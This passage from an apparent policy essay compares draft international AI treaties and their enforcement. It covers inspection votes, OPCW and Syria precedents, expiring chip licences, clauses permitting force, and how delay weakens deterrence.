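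Both drafts have weaker inspection rules than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it, but the drafts require council approval first. The accused state would also have to approve the inspectors, although staff would keep lists of acceptable inspectors to limit the delay. An AI agreement should copy the Convention's rule, which makes the accused state find the votes to stop an inspection.

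Findings of breach could work the same way. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If an AI agreement used this rule, an independent panel's finding would stand unless the United States and China both wanted to overturn it. But the United States refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body. From December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing. The two-member council for AI would have a similar weakness, because either member could block the budget or the appointment of the head of its technical staff.

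### Agreements without penalties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government AI safety institutes would test each model above a compute threshold during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to pause development. The proposal requires the United States and China to join and would ideally cover military models too.

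The proposal is an outline rather than a treaty text, and it specifies no vote, penalty or deadline. It also does not say which country's institute would decide. Scholefield and colleagues note that some tests need security clearance and deep access to a model, so an institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. An American institute might then have to judge an American laboratory, and the American government would have to order the pause. If the government refused, the other members would have no agreed response.

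A judgement about risk is also easier to dispute than a count of operations. The UK's institute has acknowledged that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government that wanted to keep a project going could commission its own tests and publish the more favourable results. The advantage of the proposal is that it would allow a large but safe model, which a fixed limit would ban unless the members granted an exemption.

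Scholefield and colleagues also review a stronger idea from other researchers, in which an international organisation would certify states that met its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states to keep their certificates. There is some evidence for using trade in this way, as a 2022 review of international treaties found that they had been more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms.

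The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only one of the four texts that governments have signed. The Council, which is separate from the EU, is a human rights organisation with 46 member states. Its convention opened for signature in September 2024 and takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. The United States signed in 2024, but the convention binds only states that ratify it. China has not signed.

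Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, a state must report to a conference of the members on how it applies the convention to public authorities and companies. It must also have a national body to oversee compliance. Members who disagree about the convention are supposed to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The conference can discuss a member's failure but cannot suspend or fine it. The convention excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention may improve national laws, but it would provide no means of stopping a secret government project.

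| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Scholefield and colleagues | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects a breach | Technical staff, whistleblowers, and separate American and Chinese verification teams | An international agency, members' intelligence services and whistleblowers | AI safety institutes, inspectors and chip monitoring | Each member's own oversight body |
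| Who declares it | Executive Council | Executive Council | Institutes judge the risk, but nobody has the task of declaring a breach | Nobody |
| Vote | Consensus, at first of the United States and China | Majority of a 15-member council | Not specified | None |
| Penalty | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation to use force | The same | None specified | None |
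| How soon | Accused replies within 5 days and admits inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call; no deadline for a penalty | The same | No deadline | First report within two years of joining |
| Can a great power block it? | Yes, if it is on the Council | Not by its own vote | In practice yes, by not ordering a pause | There is no penalty to block |
| States outside | No access to AI chips, and possible use of force | Chip sales normally refused, and possible use of force | No specific rule | May join by invitation |

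### The lesson Wasil and colleagues draw from Syria

Wasil and colleagues compared five sets of security agreements, covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and export controls. They conclude from Syria that a treaty body that relies on outside institutions for enforcement can face political deadlock. They ask what an AI institution should be able to do alone, and how far it should depend on the Security Council or on individual members.

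One paper overstates the problem by claiming that the OPCW can only report violations to the Security Council. Its own case study describes the OPCW's powers to suspend a member's rights and recommend collective measures, which proved weak against Syria but did not depend on the Council.

Outside enforcement can work. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 deal, 13 years after an opposition group had exposed the programme. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the agency's inspectors were still finding that Iran complied. A state considering whether to give up dangerous AI work in return for sanctions relief would therefore have reason to doubt that the relief would last.

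The councils proposed in the two superintelligence drafts could require a violator to surrender its AI hardware, a much heavier penalty than losing its voting rights. But neither council could take the hardware from a government that refused. Each would depend on its members for sanctions and force, as the OPCW did. Both drafts also list an appeal to the Security Council among the steps that should normally come before force, even though a permanent member could veto action there.

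### Penalties that need no vote

An agreement can avoid some obstruction by making a benefit expire unless other states renew it. Russia closed the Joint Investigative Mechanism by blocking the renewal of its mandate. If a violator's access to chips needed renewal, blocking it would hurt the violator instead of the investigators.

The simplest proposed penalty is to restrict supply. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have the agency track every sale of AI chips, normally approving sales between members and refusing sales to anyone else. For chipmaking machines, the agency would first assess whether the buyer was likely to divert them or leave the treaty. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A state that left would lose access to new chips with no further vote, but a state that broke the rules and stayed would still count as a member until the council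 acted.

Under the same draft, if the agency decided that it could no longer verify what a data centre was doing, the owner would have to switch off the chips already in use there, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. A government that obstructed inspectors would face a heavy penalty before anyone had proved that a forbidden training run had taken place. But somebody in that country would still have to turn off the power, and a government that had just expelled the inspectors might not give the order.

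Expiring licences would deal with that by putting the control in the chip itself. They could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds each chip with a protected clock or usage counter and a way to recognise valid licences.
2. The licensing bodies issue a coded licence that allows the chip to run for, say, 30 days.
3. Before it expires, the owner applies for another one and shows that inspectors have had access.
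4. If the licensing bodies do not sign, the chip slows down or stops when the old licence runs out.

With 30-day licences, a violator's chips would run for at most 30 days after the licensing bodies refused to renew. Syria kept its voting rights for more than a year after the first attribution report.

The number of signatures required would determine who could impose the penalty. If a chip needs signatures from *k* of *n* licensing bodies, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them could stop it by refusing to sign.

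| Licensing bodies | Signatures needed | Refusals that stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

If the United States and China were the only two licensors and both had to sign, either could stop the other's chips. If three of five licensors had to sign, an accused licensor could keep its chips running with the support of only two others. Requiring four of five seems a reasonable compromise, because the accused would need the support of three others, and a single hostile government could not shut anyone down. The licences would still depend on political decisions, but if the licensors failed to agree, the chips would stop instead of continuing to run.

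Scher and colleagues mention such hardware licences as a way to make withdrawal harder, but leave them out of their draft. They also suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable those clusters. A third option is to put important data centres in other countries, which could seize the equipment if its owner left the agreement. That would need no new chip technology, but it would expose the host country to pressure from both sides.

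### Error, abuse and circumvention

Automatic penalties can also be triggered by mistake. A failed licensing server or a false alarm could stop chips that hospitals and banks depend on. Slowing the chips first and giving the owner a few days to appeal would reduce the harm. Longer licences would make accidental shutdowns less frequent, but they would also let a real violator keep using its chips for longer. A switch that permanently disables the chips is much harder to justify, because nobody could undo the damage if the accusation was false.

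Deliberate abuse worries governments more. If the United States could stop Chinese data centres, it might threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. In a war, an enemy could shut down military and civilian computing on the first day. Sharing the power to sign among several states would reduce this risk, but military planners would still not want vital systems to depend on foreign approval. Governments would probably demand an exemption for their armed forces, which could be used to conceal a secret project.

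Owners could also try to get around the locks. Existing chips do not have them, and Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install updated software. They also think owners could probably defeat remote checks if nobody knew where the chips were. Someone with physical access might remove a lock, and a thief who stole the signing keys could issue false licences. China could build chips without locks in its own factories. So the locks could supplement inspectors and a register of chips, but not replace them.

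The technology is also immature. Scholefield and colleagues rank hardware-based verification as the least feasible of four approaches, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial intelligence, and note that it might require owners to replace or modify their existing chips. A government that wants an agreement soon should therefore start with sales controls and inspection rights, and require locks in new chips after independent engineers have tried to break them.

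Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. This would weaken any penalty that relies on chips. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years, barely above the drafts' threshold for monitoring training. Both drafts therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods. Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few researchers could break it with ordinary computers.

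The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long even a large secret project can last. According to Wasil and colleagues, it employed more than 50,000 people after the Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspectors. The programme began in 1973, and Western governments learned its scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. To encourage informants, both superintelligence drafts require members to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. These protections might be more useful than chip locks against a secret research project.

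### Clauses that permit force

Article XII of both superintelligence drafts goes beyond anything in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member with "credible evidence" that a state is building superintelligence, or is about to, could take "Protective Actions" against it. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and the bombing of data centres. The member could act without a prior vote, even if the target had not joined the agreement.

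The drafts also limit the use of force, which must be necessary, proportionate and, except in an emergency, a last resort. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. But in the two-member version, the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

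Scher and colleagues argue that some leaders may wrongly think superintelligence is worth having, and that only the threat of force may deter them. They think states that feared for their survival would attack whether or not an agreement allowed it. Writing rules for such attacks into the agreement would at least warn potential violators and restrict what an attacker may do. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, even a harmful strike might be better than waiting.

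That case depends on governments sharing the belief about extinction. It is much weaker for an agreement with more limited aims, such as safety testing or incident reporting. A missed report or a training run slightly above a limit could not justify bombing a city where engineers work.

The legal basis is doubtful too. The drafts invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept that a state may act just before an attack begins, but the danger from a model may be years away or may never arise. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it, and even among members, the Charter prevails over any conflicting agreement.

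The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite do not settle whether force would work. They mention the cyberattack, discovered in 2010, that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. They acknowledge that precedent proves only that governments can take such action. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the 1998 bombing and did not return for almost four years. The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again eight months after the 2025 strikes. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and neither did Syria when American missiles hit it.

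An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. A promise not to retaliate would be unlikely to hold once bombs had fallen, and the victim might not believe that the attack would stop at data centres. Fear of a strike would also encourage governments to put computers underground and hide their locations, which would make inspections harder. Each state would judge the evidence of a breach for itself, under pressure to act before it was too late, when intelligence services are most likely to make a serious mistake.

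An AI agreement would be safer without a special permission to use force. States would keep whatever right of self-defence the UN Charter gives them, and no government could claim that the treaty had approved its attack in advance. Omitting the permission would remove one threat against a reckless project, but that threat would be credible mainly against weak states, which are also the easiest to stop by withholding chips.

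### What delay does to a penalty

A government that weighs up a breach will compare what it expects to gain with what it expects to lose. Let *G* be the gain, *C* the cost of the penalty, *p* the probability that the penalty comes, and *t* the delay in years. People usually give less weight to costs in the distant future, so let *d* be the weight that a cost one year away has compared with the same cost today. The penalty deters the breach only if

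*p* × *d*ᵗ × *C* > *G*.

Suppose the probability of a penalty is 0.5 and the government's annual discount factor is 0.8. A penalty imposed after four years then counts for 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.205, of the loss it causes, so that loss must be more than about 4.9 times the gain from the breach to deter it. If the penalty comes after three months, the loss needs to be only about 2.1 times the gain. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a government considering a breach of an AI agreement. A leader who expects to leave office soon might discount the future much more heavily.

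| Delay | Minimum penalty if probability is 0.5 | Minimum penalty if probability is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times the gain | 5.0 times |
| 3 months | 2.1 times | 5.3 times |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 4 years | 4.9 times | 12.2 times |

The second column of results, however, shows that a penalty that would come within three months, but has only a one-in-five chance of being imposed, must be heavier than one that would come in four years and has an even chance. Faster procedures would therefore achieve little if members rarely detected a breach or a veto usually protected the violator.

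The formula also treats the gain from a breach as fixed, which suits Syria better than AI. A chemical attack may help an army take a town, but it does not make the next attack more powerful. A secret AI project could become more valuable every month until someone stopped it.

METR tracked AI progress in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) by estimating the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

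The OPCW suspended Syria four years after the attacks on Ltamenah. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, the current pace, it would grow about 4,100-fold in four years and by about 70 per cent in three months. Even if it doubled about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. The four-year figures are not reliable forecasts, because METR already considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. A secret project with fewer chips would also probably advance more slowly than the whole industry has.

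An agreement could make a violator's lead last longer than it would in open competition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If every other member had stopped training larger models, they could not start catching up with the violator until they had discovered the breach, decided to resume their own work and reassembled their teams.

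A lasting lead could also weaken the penalty. The violator might use its better models to design replacements for the chips its suppliers withheld, or to defend its data centres against sabotage. Other governments might want access to those models and become less willing to impose sanctions. If the gain doubled over the four years and the penalty hurt only half as much as planned, the planned penalty would have to be about 20 times the original gain instead of 4.9 times. If the lead became large enough for the violator to ignore everyone else, no later penalty would deter it.

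A measure that stops the work is more useful than one that only punishes it afterwards. An expired chip licence would interrupt a training run, while the loss of voting rights would not. The interruption has to come before the run ends, because after that the violator has the model, can copy it, and needs far fewer chips to use it than to train it.

The two superintelligence drafts already contain part of a solution. Their technical staff could pause a declared training run if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour, and in an emergency the head of the staff could immediately tighten the compute limits for 30 days. An AI agreement could extend this power to suspected breaches. The staff would order an immediate pause while inspectors examined the site, and the pause would end after 30 days unless an independent panel found enough evidence to continue it. A company paused by mistake would lose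 a month of training, for which it could claim compensation. This would work against the United States or China only if neither could cancel the order, but the two-member council's rules would allow either to do so.
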